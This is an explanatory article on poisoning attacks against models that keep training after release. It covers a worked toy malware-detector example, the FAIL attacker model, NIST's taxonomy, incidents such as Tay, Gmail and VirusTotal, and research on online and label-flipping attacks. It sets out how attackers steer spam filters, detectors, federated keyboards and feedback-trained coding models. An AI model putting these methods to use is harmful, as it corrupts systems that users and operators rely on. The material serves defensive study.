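# Poisoning attacks on models that keep training

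## How continued training moves a decision boundary

In a poisoning attack, an attacker changes what a machine-learning model learns by supplying chosen training input. Many models keep training after release on files that strangers submit, on users' reactions, or on updates that other participants compute. Anyone who contributes this input can try to steer the model without having to break into anything. Malware detectors, spam filters, phone keyboards and coding assistants all train this way in some form.

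Most of the research concerns classifiers, which are functions that take an input, described by a list of numbers (its features), and return a label. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) uses malware detectors as an example. The input is a program, the features might record which system functions it calls, and the label is "malicious" or "benign". The decision boundary is the surface in the space of possible inputs where the classifier's answer changes from one label to the other.

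Training adjusts a classifier's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. A loss function compares each prediction with the example's label, without checking whether the label is correct, and assigns a small penalty for a confident match and a large one for a confident mismatch. The gradient of the loss gives how fast the loss would rise as each parameter increased. A gradient step moves the parameters a short distance in the direction opposite the gradient to reduce the loss on the current examples, and the learning rate controls how far they move.

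### One false label, worked through

A toy malware detector reads a single number x from each file and computes a score p = 1 / (1 + e^−(wx + b)), with a weight w and a bias b. It flags a file as malicious when p exceeds 0.5, so its decision boundary is where wx + b = 0, or x = −b/w. If w starts at 1 and b at 0, the boundary is at x = 0, and the detector catches a malicious file at x = 1, which scores 0.73.

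The usual loss for such a model is −ln p when the label is "malicious" and −ln(1 − p) when it is "benign". With y = 1 for malicious and y = 0 for benign, the gradient is (p − y)x for the weight and p − y for the bias. An attacker gets one point into the training data, x = 2, with the false label "benign". The detector scores that point 0.88, so the gradient is 1.76 for the weight and 0.88 for the bias. With a learning rate of 0.5, one step takes the weight from 1 to 0.12 and the bias from 0 to −0.44. This moves the boundary from 0 to about 3.7, and the malicious file at x = 1 now passes as benign.

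| | Weight | Bias | Boundary | Score of the malicious file at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |
| One step on x = 2, true label | 1.12 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 0.76 |
| One step on x = 2, false label | 0.12 | −0.44 | 3.7 | 0.42 |
| Same false label, in a batch of 100 | 0.991 | −0.004 | 0.004 | 0.73 |

The true label would have barely moved the boundary, because the gradient scales with the error and the detector's score for that point was already nearly right. A false label on a point that the model scores with confidence causes close to the largest update possible at that value of x. The damage is also rather crude, because the weight is now almost zero. Scores range only from 0.39 to 0.50 between x = 0 and x = 3.7, so the detector's one feature has little effect on its output.

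An evasion attack alters an input at the time of use so that an unchanged model misjudges it. Here, the attacker would rework the malicious file until its x falls below 0. Poisoning moves the boundary instead, so the file can stay the same. Suciu and colleagues note that this makes poisoning the option for someone who cannot alter the sample, such as a developer who wants a detector to block a competitor's harmless app.

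Training usually averages the gradient over a batch rather than taking a full step on one example. If the same false point is in a batch with 99 others whose gradients cancel out, its effect on the weight and bias shrinks a hundredfold. The weight falls to 0.991 and the bias to −0.004. The boundary moves over 800 times less than before, because its position depends on the ratio of the bias to the weight, and the weight no longer falls sharply. Poisoning one such batch this way therefore gains the attacker almost nothing.

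If the attacker instead places one such point in every batch, and the other 99 still have no effect on the boundary, the model's score for the malicious file at x = 1 falls below 0.5 after about ninety steps. In practice, honest examples would slow the attack, because they push back harder as the boundary moves over them. But an attacker who can see the current parameters could speed it up by choosing a more damaging point at each step. How much an attack achieves therefore depends heavily on how often the attacker can contribute and what they see between contributions.

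### Who supplies the input

*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, a 2014 work on attacks against classifiers, singled out models that learn online and models that retrain on data collected during use as exposed. Today four training loops cover most cases.

Malware detectors mostly rely on periodic retraining because of concept drift, which is real change over time in the data they classify. In malware, much of that change is deliberate. According to *Trident* (2026), a study of malware detection, developers often submit early versions of their programs to public scanning services, read the verdicts and rework the code until nothing flags it. Operators respond by retraining at fixed intervals, or only when a statistical test detects drift; *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares the two policies.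 Under both, the files come from the field and include whatever malware authors chose to release, while the labels come from human analysts or antivirus engines. Analysts are expensive, but *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) approached the performance of full labelling with 10% of the labels. It did better still by adding the model's own most confident predictions as labels, with no outside check on them.

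An online learner takes a gradient step on each batch as it arrives. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) write this update as θ(t+1) = θ(t) − β∇L(S(t); θ(t)), where θ(t) is the model's current parameters, β is the learning rate, and L(S(t); θ(t)) is the loss on the latest batch S(t). In a recommendation system, users supply that batch through their feedback. A contributor to a live stream can be an adaptive attacker, watching the model and tailoring each contribution to its current state. Someone who poisons a fixed data set has to finish before training begins and cannot know the order of the batches.

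Live streams also make the poisoning rate, the attacker's share of the training input, hard to define, because it depends on the period measured. In one of Pang and colleagues' set-ups, the attacker controls every example for two passes through the data, after forty clean passes. The poisoning rate is 100% of each batch during the attack, but under 5% of everything the model has trained on.

In federated learning, participants keep their data and send gradients or model updates to a server. *Beyond Assumptions* (2025) describes a round of the standard algorithm, federated averaging. The server sends the current parameters to the participants, and some of them train on their own examples for a few passes and return the resulting parameters. The server averages these, giving more weight to participants with more examples, and sends out the result. Because the server never receives the examples,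 a dishonest participant can return any numbers, and the only safeguard is the rule for combining them. Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers.

What an attacker can do depends on who computes the gradient, as *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) points out. A participant who sends gradients can mount a gradient attack by sending any false gradient. One who sends examples can only poison the data, because the learner computes the gradients itself and some gradients correspond to no possible example. In Google's older federated system, which trained next-word prediction on Android among other things, phones computed gradients and uploaded them. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, which now trains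 models for the Gboard keyboard. In the new system, phones upload encrypted training examples, and isolated server hardware that the operator cannot look into does the training. Google made the change for privacy and practicality, but as described, it also prevents a malicious phone from sending an arbitrary gradient.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number that scores the outcome, and adjusts its parameters to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model on whether users accept or reject suggestions. That model handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours for Composer, the company's coding model. In each cycle, Cursor collects users' responses to the current version, converts them into rewards, updates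 the weights, tests for regressions and deploys the new version. Cursor says most other providers release a new model every few months. Because Cursor's code computes the rewards from users' responses, a false response can produce a false reward.

### What attackers want, and what they can do without

The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes poisoning, which happens during training, from evasion, which happens after deployment. These stages overlap for a model that keeps training, because a file that someone submits for classification today may become a training example next week. The attacker's goal is a more reliable way to distinguish the two attacks.

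An availability attack, sometimes called denial of service, makes the whole model useless or stops it learning. Operators who track accuracy will usually notice, as NIST observes, though perhaps only after the damage is done. A targeted attack changes the answer on only one or a few chosen inputs, so overall accuracy barely changes. A backdoor attack makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a planted pattern, called the trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. This is harder to carry out because the attacker must get the trigger into both the training data and the later input. The toy detector is vulnerable mainly to availability attacks because, with only two parameters, it cannot misclassify one file and still classify that file's neighbours correctly, as a large network can.

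The toy example assumes that the attacker can get a file mislabeled. A malware author can supply a file, but as Suciu and colleagues stress, the engineers who train the detector assign its label. Clean-label poisoning works within that restriction, so every poisoned example carries its correct label. Suppose the attacker writes a harmless program for which x = 2. An analyst correctly labels it benign, and the arithmetic above stays the same.

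In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) altered a picture of, say, a dog so slightly that people still saw a dog, but the network's internal features for it resembled those of one particular fish. Retraining on the altered picture with the label "dog" moves the boundary so that the picture falls on the dog side, and the fish falls there too because its features are similar. In their first experiment, only the network's last layer was retrained. One poisoned image was enough to get the target image misclassified in all 1,099 trials. It rotated the layer's boundary by 23 degrees on average and lowered accuracy on other images by about 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. The set-up favoured the attack because the layer had more weights (2,048) than there were training images (1,801), so it was bound to fit every image.

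When all the layers retrained, the attack needed around 50 poisoned images and succeeded at most 60% of the time. The last layer's boundary hardly rotated. With a single poisoned image, the earlier layers instead changed their features so that the image was again grouped with its own class. In a deep network, the boundary in input space can therefore move even when the last layer's boundary barely does, since the target's classification changed wherever the attack succeeded.

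### Where the idea came from

NIST traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers used fabricated network traffic to mislead a program that generates signatures for computer worms. In 2008, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, described an attack on SpamBayes, which scores each word by how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. The researchers assumed that an organisation would retrain the filter about once a week. They sent it emails containing whole dictionaries. Once the filter had trained on these emails as spam, it counted ordinary words as evidence of spam, even in legitimate mail. After training on 101 such emails, 1% of a training set of 10,000, the filter was no longer worth using. Because the emails really were spam, the attack was an early example of what Shafahi and colleagues named clean-label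 poisoning a decade later.

The 1% figure understates how much text the attack requires, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledge. At 2% of the messages, the attack emails contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail. A narrower version targeted a single expected message, such as a rival's bid for a contract, by filling the attack emails with words likely to appear in it. Guessing 30% of the words changed how 60% of the 20 tested messages were classified. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, dates targeted poisoning only to 2017, which seems late given this earlier attack. The survey also counts Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a case of poisoning in practice. Tay was supposed to learn language from its users and learned offensive statements.

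These early attacks used rules of thumb. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, treated the choice of poison as an optimisation problem. A support vector machine places its boundary so as to leave the widest margin between two classes. They computed how small shifts in one training point would change the machine's error, then moved the point in the direction that increased it. On pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images, a single optimised point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20% in the runs they showed, much more than a random false label did. They assumed an attacker who knows the training data. They also had to limit how far the point could move, because in a linear model, as in the toy detector, a more distant point can shift the boundary more.

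In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) study an attacker who knows the model and can add data to the stream but cannot alter existing data. The detector uses the average of past network traffic as its centre and flags whatever lies too far from it. By sending points just inside the limit, always on the same side, the attacker drags the centre along until the real attack looks normal. If the detector averages all past traffic, the number of points needed grows exponentially with the distance the centre must move, but the detector also adapts poorly to legitimate changes in traffic. If it keeps only a fixed number of recent points, the number needed grows only linearly. When the attacker's share of the traffic is limited, Kloft and Laskov prove a strict upper bound on how far the centre moves.

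## What the attacker must know, control and spend

These early studies assumed very different attackers. The attacker in Biggio, Nelson and Laskov's work knew the victim's training data, whereas the dictionary emails that ruined SpamBayes worked without it. Comparing such results requires a common way to describe attackers. Suciu and colleagues proposed the FAIL model, named after its four dimensions: features, algorithm, instances and leverage. The first three cover what the attacker knows, and leverage covers what they can change.

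### The FAIL model

Feature knowledge is the set of features the attacker can read. For the toy detector, it means knowing how the detector computes x from a file. Commercial malware detectors often mix features that outsiders can work out, such as a program's system calls, with undisclosed ones, such as a reputation score. Security companies tend to hide their features more than their algorithms.

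Algorithm knowledge is what the attacker knows about the victim's model, which may be nothing, its general type, or its exact parameters. Instance knowledge is the labelled examples the attacker holds, which may be all or part of the victim's training set, or a separate collection. An attacker who lacks any of this knowledge can train a surrogate model that imitates the victim's and use it to design the poison. The poison may then work on the surrogate but fail on the real model. For instance, if the attacker has too few examples, the surrogate may have weak spots that the victim's model lacks, and the attacker will overestimate the damage.

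Leverage is the set of features the attacker can modify. A program's author can add system calls but cannot directly edit a vendor's reputation score. The features that stay fixed may cancel out the changed ones, so an attacker with little leverage needs more poison. An attacker can also change some features indirectly. One of the systems that Suciu and colleagues attacked uses tweets to predict which software flaws criminals will exploit. Someone who posts tweets to change how often certain words appear also changes the number of tweets, which may be another feature.

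Suciu and colleagues applied these dimensions to published work and found that many attacks and defences rested on unstated assumptions. One filter, for example, depended on the attacker not knowing the training set, but their attack got past it without that knowledge.

### Five kinds of access

The table adds how often the attacker can contribute and what they see between contributions, neither of which is covered by the four dimensions. It starts with the least access.

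| What the attacker does | What they see of the model | Who computes the gradient or update | A position that allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submits data once, and others label it | Nothing | The learner | Author of a file on a public scanning service |
| Submits data repeatedly | Its answers | The learner | Spammer who also holds accounts with the mail provider |
| Submits data each round | Its current weights | The learner | Member of a shared detector that sends everyone the latest model and collects their raw data |
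| Submits gradients each round | Its current weights | The attacker | Phone in Google's older federated system |
| Alters rewards or observations | Often only its behaviour | The learner | Cursor user who rejects good suggestions, or someone who controls a sensor |

The operator partly controls how much an attacker can learn. A malware author who uploads one file and leaves learns nothing, but if the service displays its verdicts, the author can upload variants and compare the results. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes underground services that test files against all antivirus software. Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, advised operators to delay their feedback and withhold details such as confidence values.

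An attacker's control over labels does not follow the order of the table. A malware author cannot choose the label even after a hundred uploads, but a Gmail user who reports a message as "not spam" supplies one directly, without seeing the filter's weights.

Joint training often lets every participant see the weights. In *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training*, Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal (2020) studied an intrusion detector that 247 computers trained together. Over 24 hours, each computer counted how often one program launched another and sent its table of counts to a server. The server combined the tables and sent the result back to every computer. The detector treats a launch as suspicious if both programs are common but the pair is rare, as when a word processor opens a command line.

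An attacker who took over one of these computers could read the global model and see how rare a planned launch was, but could not see what the other computers would report next. Kirichenko and colleagues calculated how many extra launches of a pair the attacker would have to report for it to look ordinary. Reporting exactly that number worked about half the time. Reporting 20% more worked every time on the pairs they tested.

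They also tried reporting negative counts, to make the two programs look rarer individually and the pair less odd by comparison. No computer could record a negative number of launches, so a server that checks its input can discard such a table. A server that collected the raw events and counted them itself would never receive negative counts. False gradients are harder to screen because, as Bouaziz and colleagues point out, no simple test can tell whether a gradient is legitimate.

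Comparisons of data poisoning with gradient attacks have often been unfair, because gradient attackers could usually recompute their attack at every step while data poisoners had to fix theirs in advance. Bouaziz and colleagues gave both attackers the same access. They see the weights and know the rules for combining gradients and updating the model. They can't see the honest examples in the current batch, but they have a substitute data set from the same distribution.

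Altering rewards or observations, the table's last row, is a separate route and not necessarily the most powerful. A user who alters rewards by rejecting good code suggestions may know nothing about the model. NIST describes a related risk for observations at industrial plants, where operators often retrain attack detectors on data from the running plant because its normal signals drift. An attacker who imitates a corrupted sensor's signals during retraining can teach the detector to ignore those signals in a later attack.

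### Why poisoning rates are hard to compare

Suppose a model trains on 50,000 honest examples for 50 passes, and two research groups each report an attack with a poisoning rate of 1%. In the first attack, the attacker chooses the poisoned examples in advance and adds them to the data set, which takes about 505 examples (1% of 50,505). In the second, the attacker adds one new poisoned example to every 99 honest ones in each batch, which takes about 505 examples per pass and about 25,000 over all 50 passes.

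Poison makes up the same share of training in both cases, since the model trains on each of the 505 fixed examples 50 times. But the second attacker has to produce and deliver 50 times as many examples, and can fit each one to the model's current weights. A result at "1% of each batch" therefore does not show what an attacker could do with 1% of a stored data set.

A rate per batch also leaves out how many batches the attacker reaches. Suciu and colleagues tried poisoning an image classifier by filling 4, 16 or all 32 places in a batch with poisoned images. An attacker who puts too few in each batch has to control more batches, but too many, combined with a high learning rate, can damage the whole model when the attacker only wanted to change one answer.

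Shares of participants are even harder to convert. The attacker in the intrusion-detector experiments always controlled one of 247 computers, or 0.4% of the participants. In one test, Kirichenko and colleagues reported other rare pairs so that the target pair no longer stood out, without changing the target's own count. Adding 9,047 launches, about 0.04% of the 22.5 million in the global model, lowered the target from anomaly category 50 to 30 (higher numbers are more suspicious). Moving a different pair from category 40 to 10 took 345,466 launches, or about 1.5% of the total.

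A typical computer reported about 91,000 launches a day, so the larger attack would have raised its count almost fivefold and looked odd. But one computer reported 5.6 million, a quarter of all the data, and the same attack from that machine would have raised its count by only 6%. One participant can therefore account for 0.4% of a system or 25% of it, depending on which one the attacker compromises and whether the server limits each participant's weight.

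These percentages may not measure the attacker's real expense. To influence a model that trains on Twitter posts, for example, an attacker might have to run a network of bots. Bursztein recommends capping how much training data any small group of users or internet addresses can supply. Under such a cap, an attacker has to spend more on accounts than on individual reports, and black-market forums routinely sell both accounts and addresses.

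### NIST's classes of poisoning

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the current edition of the US government's taxonomy, classifies attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker with full knowledge of the system is "white-box" and one with little or none is "black-box". NIST refers readers to the FAIL model for the "gray-box" range between them. The table lists NIST's poisoning classes for predictive AI, the part of the taxonomy that covers classifiers.

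| Class | NIST identifier | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | NISTAML.013 | Control of some training data |
| Clean-label poisoning | NISTAML.012 | Control of some training data, but not of its labels |
| Targeted poisoning | NISTAML.024 | Control of some training data |
| Backdoor poisoning | NISTAML.021 and .023 | Control of some training data and of the later input |
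| Model poisoning | NISTAML.011 and .026 | Control of the model's parameters, or of updates sent to it |
| Supply-chain model poisoning | NISTAML.051 | A role in supplying the model or its components |

The classes overlap. The altered dog picture from *Poison Frogs!* has a clean label, but NIST discusses that attack under targeted poisoning. Model poisoning covers very different levels of access. One attacker may only be able to send a false gradient from a single phone, while another can rewrite the parameters. The list also has no separate class for reward poisoning. The classes are useful as a shared vocabulary, but a class name alone does not specify the attacker's position or budget.

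### Attacks outside the laboratory

NIST considers poisoning difficult to carry out in practice and gives three real examples: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Google's Gmail filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. Short summaries of these cases imply more than the original accounts support.

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it had posted racist messages. NIST attributes the messages to real-time updates from users' conversations, and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, also lists the incident as poisoning. Microsoft's early explanations differed. In one, which Ingram (2016) reported for *Fortune*, the company said that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". In another, in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting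 skills".

Tay had a simpler weakness. It would repeat whatever a user wrote after "repeat after me". flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016) reviewed tens of thousands of tweets and concluded that users had dictated almost all the offensive ones. On the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, followed the discussion on the message board 4chan. Users there had been provoking Tay for almost six hours, with little effect by Thomas's account, before one of them found the command and someone posted instructions five minutes later.

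Thomas at first called this poisoning because he thought Tay added the dictated text to its language system and reused it. He withdrew the claim later the same day because he had found no evidence of reuse. His analysis built on flyingpenguin's, so the two are not independent, and he had no access to Tay's code. A report in The Verge, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, confirmed that many of the worst tweets were copies but noted that some of the stranger ones came unprompted, which is some evidence for poisoning. Thomas checked the thread behind one unprompted example from Business Insider, a garbled sentence linking Ricky Gervais to Hitler, and thought it looked like an ordinary error of text generation. Repeating a sentence on request requires no change to a model's parameters. On this evidence, Tay is a poor example of poisoning, though it does show how quickly a crowd will attack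 a public system.

A less famous bot in Exploring Possibility Space fits the definition better, though the only evidence is its developer's comment on a web forum. The bot began making racist remarks a day or two after it went live, and the developer used the logs to trace them to one abusive user. He left it running to see whether it would recover. Some months later it was much less racist but still produced an occasional slur.

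Bursztein gave a first-hand account of at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". This shows that organised groups have tried to poison a major commercial classifier through its feedback button. Bursztein did not say whether any attempt changed what the filter let through. NIST gives a different account, in which attackers sent millions of emails at about the time of Tay, and its wording could suggest that they succeeded.

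Bursztein also reported that in 2017, 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its app store rankings. Of these cases, this is the closest to reward poisoning, but he did not say that any model trained on the ratings.

In the VirusTotal case, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. According to MITRE ATLAS, someone had used a program to generate many variants of a single file and had submitted them within a short time. Some variants did not run but still received the ransomware label. A detector trained on them could have learned to associate harmless code with ransomware. MITRE ATLAS does not mention any detector that did so and lists the culprit as unknown, but NIST describes the purpose as making detectors misclassify that family. The incident shows that an outsider can get misleading files into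 a shared source of labels.

More recent cases are hard to find. MITRE ATLAS, updated in July 2026, includes incidents from 2025 and 2026 that involve "poisoned" AI tools, but the word usually doesn't refer to corrupting what a model learns. In July 2025, for example, someone modified an extension for Amazon's coding assistant to include instructions to wipe users' computers, but a syntax error stopped the instructions from running. In September 2025, a malicious package for AI agents secretly copied users' emails to its author. Neither attack changed what a model had learned. The prominence of such incidents is only weak evidence that poisoning of models is rare, because an operator may never notice a successful targeted attack.

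One incident in the catalogue gives a sense of how many accounts and queries a well-resourced attacker can use. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 accounts to send 16 million queries to its model Claude, seeking answers to train their own models on. A group with that many accounts could also submit a lot of feedback to a service that trains on it.

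## Poisoning a data stream while the model updates

An attacker with thousands of accounts can send a lot of data, but how far each item moves a model depends on how the model weighs new data against old. Kloft and Laskov studied a moving-average detector that accepts any point within distance r of its centre, and it is simple enough that this effect can be calculated exactly.

### Dragging a moving centre

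Suppose the detector has averaged n honest points and the attacker wants it to accept a point 3r from the centre. The centre has to move 2r towards that target. The attacker sends a point just inside the limit, on the line from the centre to the target. This point gets a weight of 1/(n + 1) in the new average, so the centre moves by r/(n + 1). The limit moves with it, so the next point can lie slightly further out and moves the centre by another r/(n + 2). After m points, the total shift is

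r × [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + m)] ≈ r ln((n + m)/n).

A shift of D radii therefore takes about n(e^D − 1) points. With n = 100, a shift of two radii takes about 640 points and a shift of five radii about 14,700. Kloft and Laskov credit this result to a 2006 analysis by Nelson and Joseph and give their own proof, which also shows that no other sequence of accepted points moves the centre faster. The number of points needed is proportional to n, so an attacker who starts when the detector has trained on a tenth as much data needs about a tenth as many points.

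If the detector instead forgets old points at a fixed rate, every new point has a weight of 1/n and moves the centre by r/n. Shifts of 2r and 5r then take only 200 and 500 points. Kloft and Laskov also tried discarding the stored point nearest to each new one, which keeps the stored data varied. In simulations with 100 stored points, the shift still grew linearly, and with many features it grew even faster than under the simpler rule.

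The analysis so far assumes that the attacker sends every point. In practice, honest traffic keeps arriving and pulls the centre back. Let ν be the attacker's share of the arriving points and d the distance the centre has moved. An attack point moves the centre outwards by r/n, while an honest point moves it back by d/n on average. The two effects balance when νr = (1 − ν)d, so the expected shift never exceeds rν/(1 − ν), however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by about 0.05r.

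| Shift needed | Points needed if the detector keeps everything (n = 100) | Points needed if it forgets at rate 1/n | Share of traffic needed if honest points keep arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18r | 20 | 18 | 15% |
| 2r | 640 | 200 | 67% |
| 5r | 14,700 | 500 | 83% |

The smallest shift in the table is the most realistic. Kloft and Laskov tested 20 types of web exploit against recorded traffic and found that they lay only 0.06r to 0.18r outside the limit. At such short distances the logarithm is almost a straight line, so keeping all past data barely helps the defender. Limiting the attacker's share of the traffic helps more. By their formula, the attacker would have to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. In a simulation of an exploit with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. That much traffic would be hard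 to generate on a busy site, but perhaps not on a quiet one.

The cap works only while the detector keeps adding honest points to its average. Once the centre has moved, some honest points fall outside the limit and the detector rejects them, so they no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a second safeguard, which stops the updates and restores a safe model if false alarms exceed a set rate. With that rate at 0.5%, the bound for an attacker with 5% of the traffic rises only from 0.053r to 0.058r.

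### Planning without seeing the future

Against the moving centre, pushing as hard as possible at every step is also the best long-term plan. This does not hold for learners in general, because a change that takes more effort now can make later changes easier. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, treat the attack as a problem in optimal control, the branch of mathematics engineers use to steer vehicles and run chemical plants.

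At each step t, the state is the pair (θ(t), z(t)), which consists of the model's current parameters and the next honest item in the stream. The attacker's action is to replace z(t) with an altered item a(t). The learner then updates by its usual rule, θ(t+1) = f(θ(t), a(t)), and the attacker pays a cost

g(t) = λ × (distance of the model from the attacker's goal) + (size of the change from z(t) to a(t)).

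λ sets how much weight the attacker gives the goal relative to the effort. The attacker tries to minimise the sum of γ^t g(t) over all steps, where γ is slightly below 1 so that later costs count for less. Depending on how the attacker defines the goal, the same formula covers driving the model towards chosen parameters, driving it away from good ones or planting a backdoor.

The attacker knows the update rule and sees the current parameters, but does not know which items will come next or how likely each one is. Zhang and colleagues handle this by treating past items as a sample of future ones. The attacker simulates a sequence of future items by drawing from the past ones, works out the best series of changes for that sequence, and makes only the first change. When the next real item arrives, the attacker plans again.

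They also prove that the attacker's loss from guessing is at most γCε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the total difference between the guessed and true probabilities and C is the highest possible cost of a step. The bound shows that the loss shrinks as the attacker gathers data, but it is very loose. At γ = 0.99, the value in their experiments, it exceeds the largest possible total cost unless ε is below about 0.01.

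In practice, the planner did much better than the bound guarantees. In one experiment, a clustering model started with centres at −2 and +2, and unpoisoned data would have moved them to −1 and +1. The attacker wanted to move them to −3 and +3. Over 500 steps, the total cost was 3,643 with no attack and 3,372 for a greedy attacker, who minimised only the cost of the current step. The planner's total cost was 1,265, almost the same as the 1,256 for an attacker who knew the whole stream in advance. The planner made large changes at first, then needed only small ones to hold the centres in place.

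Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten tasks with real data, each 300 steps long. The planner matched the attacker with full knowledge on the seven tasks where it looked 80 steps ahead, but not on the three where it looked only 20 ahead. Each task had up to 24 hours of computing time, or nearly five minutes per item, which would be too slow for a busy stream. An alternative that learned an attack policy once, from 1,000 earlier items, came close on most tasks without replanning. The experiments measured progress towards randomly chosen target models, so they do not show how much accuracy a real service would lose.

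### Attacking the final model or every model along the way

The best time to attack depends on when the model's mistakes matter. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) distinguish two settings. In the semi-online setting, an operator trains a model on a stream and uses only the final version. The attacker tries to maximise the final model's error rate, f(w(T)), where f is the error rate, w(t) is the model's weights at step t, and T is the last step. In the fully online setting, the model makes decisions throughout the stream, as a share-price predictor does. The attacker then tries to maximise the sum of the error rates at every step, f(w(1)) + … + f(w(T)).

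Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker knows the entire stream in advance, including its order, but can change at most K items. Changing an early item affects every later update, so they use the chain rule to trace its effect through all of them. Their attack changes only the features, not the labels. In their linear classifier, reversing the signs of both an item's features and its label leaves the update unchanged, so an attacker who can freely change the features gains nothing by also controlling the labels.

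They compared three ways to choose the K items. The incremental attack repeatedly adjusts whichever item has the largest effect, the interval attack changes K items in a row, and "teach-and-reinforce" makes some of the K changes at the start of the stream and spreads the rest evenly. The tests used two-class problems such as spam filtering and telling handwritten 1s from 7s. The incremental and interval attacks generally did the most damage in the semi-online setting, and teach-and-reinforce did the most in the fully online one. The best of the three also beat simple label flipping and poison designed for a fixed data set.

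When the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, semi-online attacks concentrated on the end of the stream, where few clean updates remained to undo the damage. Fully online attacks mostly concentrated on the start, to make more of the intermediate models wrong. When the learning rate fell quickly, in proportion to 1/t, attacks in both settings concentrated on the start and were more effective. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest that a model trained this way depends heavily on its first few examples.

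This seems to conflict with the result for the moving centre, where steps that shrink in the same way made the detector harder to poison. The results differ because Kloft and Laskov's attacker starts after n honest points, while Wang and Chaudhuri's can change the first item. Shrinking steps therefore protect a model only if its early data are trustworthy. Wang and Chaudhuri propose using the average of many recent versions of the model, so that no version depends on a few items, but they did not test this.

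### A critical attack strength

*Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) studies an attacker who changes only labels. In its mathematical model, a function called the teacher supplies the true labels, and a learner of the same form, the student, trains on them batch by batch. Labels are numbers whose sign gives the class. The attacker moves each label a fraction *a* of the way from its true value to a chosen false one and incurs a penalty proportional to *Ca*². The attack strength is 1/*C*, so a stronger attacker incurs a smaller penalty for the same change.

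For a linear student and very large batches, they prove that the best attack leaves the student a fraction d = 1/(C + 1) of the way from the teacher to the attacker's target. Suppose the target is the exact opposite of the truth. The student's weights are then 1 − 2d times the teacher's. At a strength of 0.5, C is 2 and d is 1/3, so the weights shrink to a third of their correct size. Every output still has the right sign, and accuracy stays at 100%. At a strength of 1 the weights reach zero, and just beyond that every sign flips and accuracy drops to 0%. (The paper's formula for accuracy has the two sides of this threshold swapped, but its derivation and plots put the collapse above 1.)

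The collapse occurs because the student correctly learns reversed labels. At a strength of 1, the attacker moves each label to zero, halfway to its opposite, and anything stronger reverses it. An operator couldn't predict the collapse from accuracy, which depends only on the signs of the outputs, but one who tracked their size would see them shrink.

Small batches make the attack easier. Margiotta and colleagues assume that the attacker applies the same fraction a to every label in a batch, which makes the attack less precise when batches are large. With batches of one, the student on average passes the halfway point at a strength of only 1/3, although accuracy then declines gradually. An attacker who can choose a separate fraction for each label keeps this advantage at any batch size.

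The attack is much harder when the attacker controls only part of each batch. In large batches, an attacker who can change a share ρ of the labels needs 1/ρ times the strength, which is ten times the strength if that share is 10%. The paper's model allows this because a label can be any number. To reach the threshold with 10% of each batch, the attacker would have to move those labels five times the distance between the true and false values, turning a true label of +1 into −9. If the learner accepts only labels between the true value and its opposite, then by the same arithmetic the attacker needs more than half of each batch.

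Experiments with real images showed a similar collapse. Margiotta and colleagues trained four kinds of model, from logistic regression to the image network ResNet18, to tell 1s from 7s or cats from dogs. For the two largest networks, only the last layer kept training during the attack. Accuracy fell sharply in every case once the attack passed a critical strength, and models trained on smaller batches were again more vulnerable.

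Margiotta and colleagues used greedy attacks, which in simulations performed only slightly worse than attacks with full knowledge of the stream. Zhang and colleagues had found greedy attacks nearly useless, but the two groups define "greedy" differently. Zhang and colleagues' greedy attacker gives no extra weight to the future. Margiotta and colleagues' attacker looks one step ahead and multiplies the damage there by a weight, 50 in their linear simulations, to stand in for all later steps. An attacker may therefore not need to plan many steps ahead if this weight is about right.

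### Preparing a collapse in advance

An ordinary attack does a little damage at each step, so an operator who watches accuracy has time to stop the training. Pang and colleagues designed accumulative poisoning to prevent this by keeping accuracy steady while making the model fragile.

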